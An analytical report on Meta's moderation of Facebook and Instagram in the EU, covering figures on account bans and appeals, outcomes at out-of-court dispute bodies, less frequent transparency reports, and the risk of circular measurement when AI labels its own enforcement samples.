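| Facebook accounts in the EU | April–September 2024 | January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 87.8 million | 108.7 million |
| Automated share | 90% | 97% |
| Appeals | 5.1 million | 3.8 million |
| Restored after an appeal | 1.46 million | 0.86 million |
| Restored accounts as a share of appeals | 29% | 23% |

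Most of the disabled accounts were probably fake, since their owners appealed only a few percent of the decisions. Meta disabled more accounts than before but restored 41% fewer. Its decisions may have improved, or it may have become stricter about appeals. Appeals still matter, because Meta restored more than 860,000 accounts in six months in the EU alone.

Meta received about 21,000 account appeals a day for Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025. If a person spent five minutes on each, Meta would need about 300 full-time reviewers. That is a small share of the reviewers it already had, so volume alone would not prevent Meta from keeping its promise there.

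Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints about posts and accounts on Facebook and Instagram. That speed, across millions of complaints, suggests that software decides many of them, but Meta does not report how many were decided by a person.

### Out-of-court disputes

Since the law took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute body.

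Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram and four other platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes more than 10,200 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. For posts that Meta had removed, it disagreed in 55% of Facebook cases and 47% of Instagram cases. People who think they have a good case are more likely to complain, so these figures are not error rates for the platforms as a whole.

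In 72% of its decisions, though, Appeals Centre Europe could not review the content because the platform had not supplied it, so it found for the user by default. The problem was worst for account bans, where platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. A default decision does not establish whether the ban was right, and the platform can ignore it.

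In its EU report for the first half of 2025, Meta counted 491 out-of-court decisions about Facebook, of which 295 went against the company. It implemented the decision in 32% of disputes. Even if all of those decisions went against Meta, it carried out only about half of the 295.

Appeals Centre Europe does not take disputes over child sexual abuse material, so it cannot help a person whom Meta wrongly bans for posting it. That person cannot appeal to the Oversight Board either. Users in the EU may still be able to go to another dispute body or a court, but users elsewhere may have only Meta's own appeals process.

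### Less frequent reports

Outside the EU, Meta's own reports are the main source on its accuracy. They improved in December 2025, when Meta began to publish worldwide precision figures, but in 2026 Meta switched from quarterly to half-yearly reports. It said it wanted to match the timing of its growing legal reporting duties, including those in the EU. That is a reasonable convenience, but EU law does not stop Meta from publishing more often.

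The change came at a bad time for anyone following the AI rollout. Meta published its third-quarter figures for 2025 on 11 December, so on the same schedule, figures for July to September 2026 would be almost due now. If Meta instead repeats the timing of its first half-yearly report, it will publish data on the second half of 2026 around March 2027, after its target date for cutting human review of some content by more than 90%.

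### AI that measures its own mistakes

In March 2026, Meta announced a plan to use AI in measuring prevalence, which could make the measurement circular. If similar models both enforce the rules and label the samples, they may miss the same violations.

Suppose that, without enforcement, 100 of every 100,000 views would be of hateful posts. Of these, 60 contain open insults and 40 contain a new code word. An LLM removes the open insults but does not recognize the code word, so 40 hateful views remain and true prevalence is about 0.04%. The result then depends on who labels the sample:

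| Who labels the sample | Hateful views recognized | Measured prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| The same LLM, or one with the same blind spot | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| A different model that recognizes half of them | 20 of 40 | 0.02% |
| People who know the code word | 40 of 40 | 0.04% |

If the same LLM filled both roles, Meta would report that it had eliminated hateful posts when it had only stopped recognizing them. Meta has not announced that it will use AI labeling to measure precision, but doing so would create a similar problem. If 100 of 1,000 removals were wrong and the labeling model repeated 80 of those mistakes, measured precision would be 98% when true precision was 90%.

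Meta has not said which model it uses to measure prevalence or how much people check its labels, so this is a risk, not a known flaw. Using AI for the task makes sense because, at a prevalence of 0.02%, a random sample needs about 500,000 views to include 100 violations, and software can label that many far more cheaply than people can. It may also be more consistent than reviewers, whose changing training and workflows made the 2025 figures hard to compare.

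Meta could keep the benefits and avoid the circularity by having people label part of the sample without seeing the AI's answers, then using the differences to correct its estimate. A small random selection would not be enough, because 10,000 views would contain only about two violations. Meta would also need to add posts that the AI may have missed, such as ones that users reported or a different model flagged, and adjust the estimate because those posts were not chosen at random. Labeling one period's sample with both the old and new methods would show how much of any change in prevalence came from the switch.

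Meta already has people check its new enforcement tools before a full launch, but people who work for Meta are independent only of the model, not of the company. For a check independent of both, outside auditors or researchers would have to label a sample of posts themselves, including posts that Meta had removed.

### The human rights report

Meta's *Human rights report* for 2025 does not assess the shift to AI enforcement. It covers only that year, though Meta completed it after the March 2026 announcement and mentioned a board opinion published that month. Meta based the report on a risk assessment from 2022, at least two years before the company disclosed that LLMs were helping with enforcement decisions.

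Some of the risks in the report apply directly to the new systems. Meta acknowledges that its enforcement may limit free expression and that some languages are harder to moderate than others. Its example of progress on languages is a set of speech-recognition models that covers more than 1,600 of them. Turning speech into text lets software process more posts, but it doesn't show that the software judges them correctly.

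Meta presents the January 2025 changes mainly as a way to protect free expression. It adds that it may still search for hateful conduct without waiting for reports in countries facing conflict or crisis, as it did in Libya. This partly addresses the board's concern that waiting for reports could be most dangerous in such places. Meta gives no figures on how much hateful content it found there or how often it was wrong.
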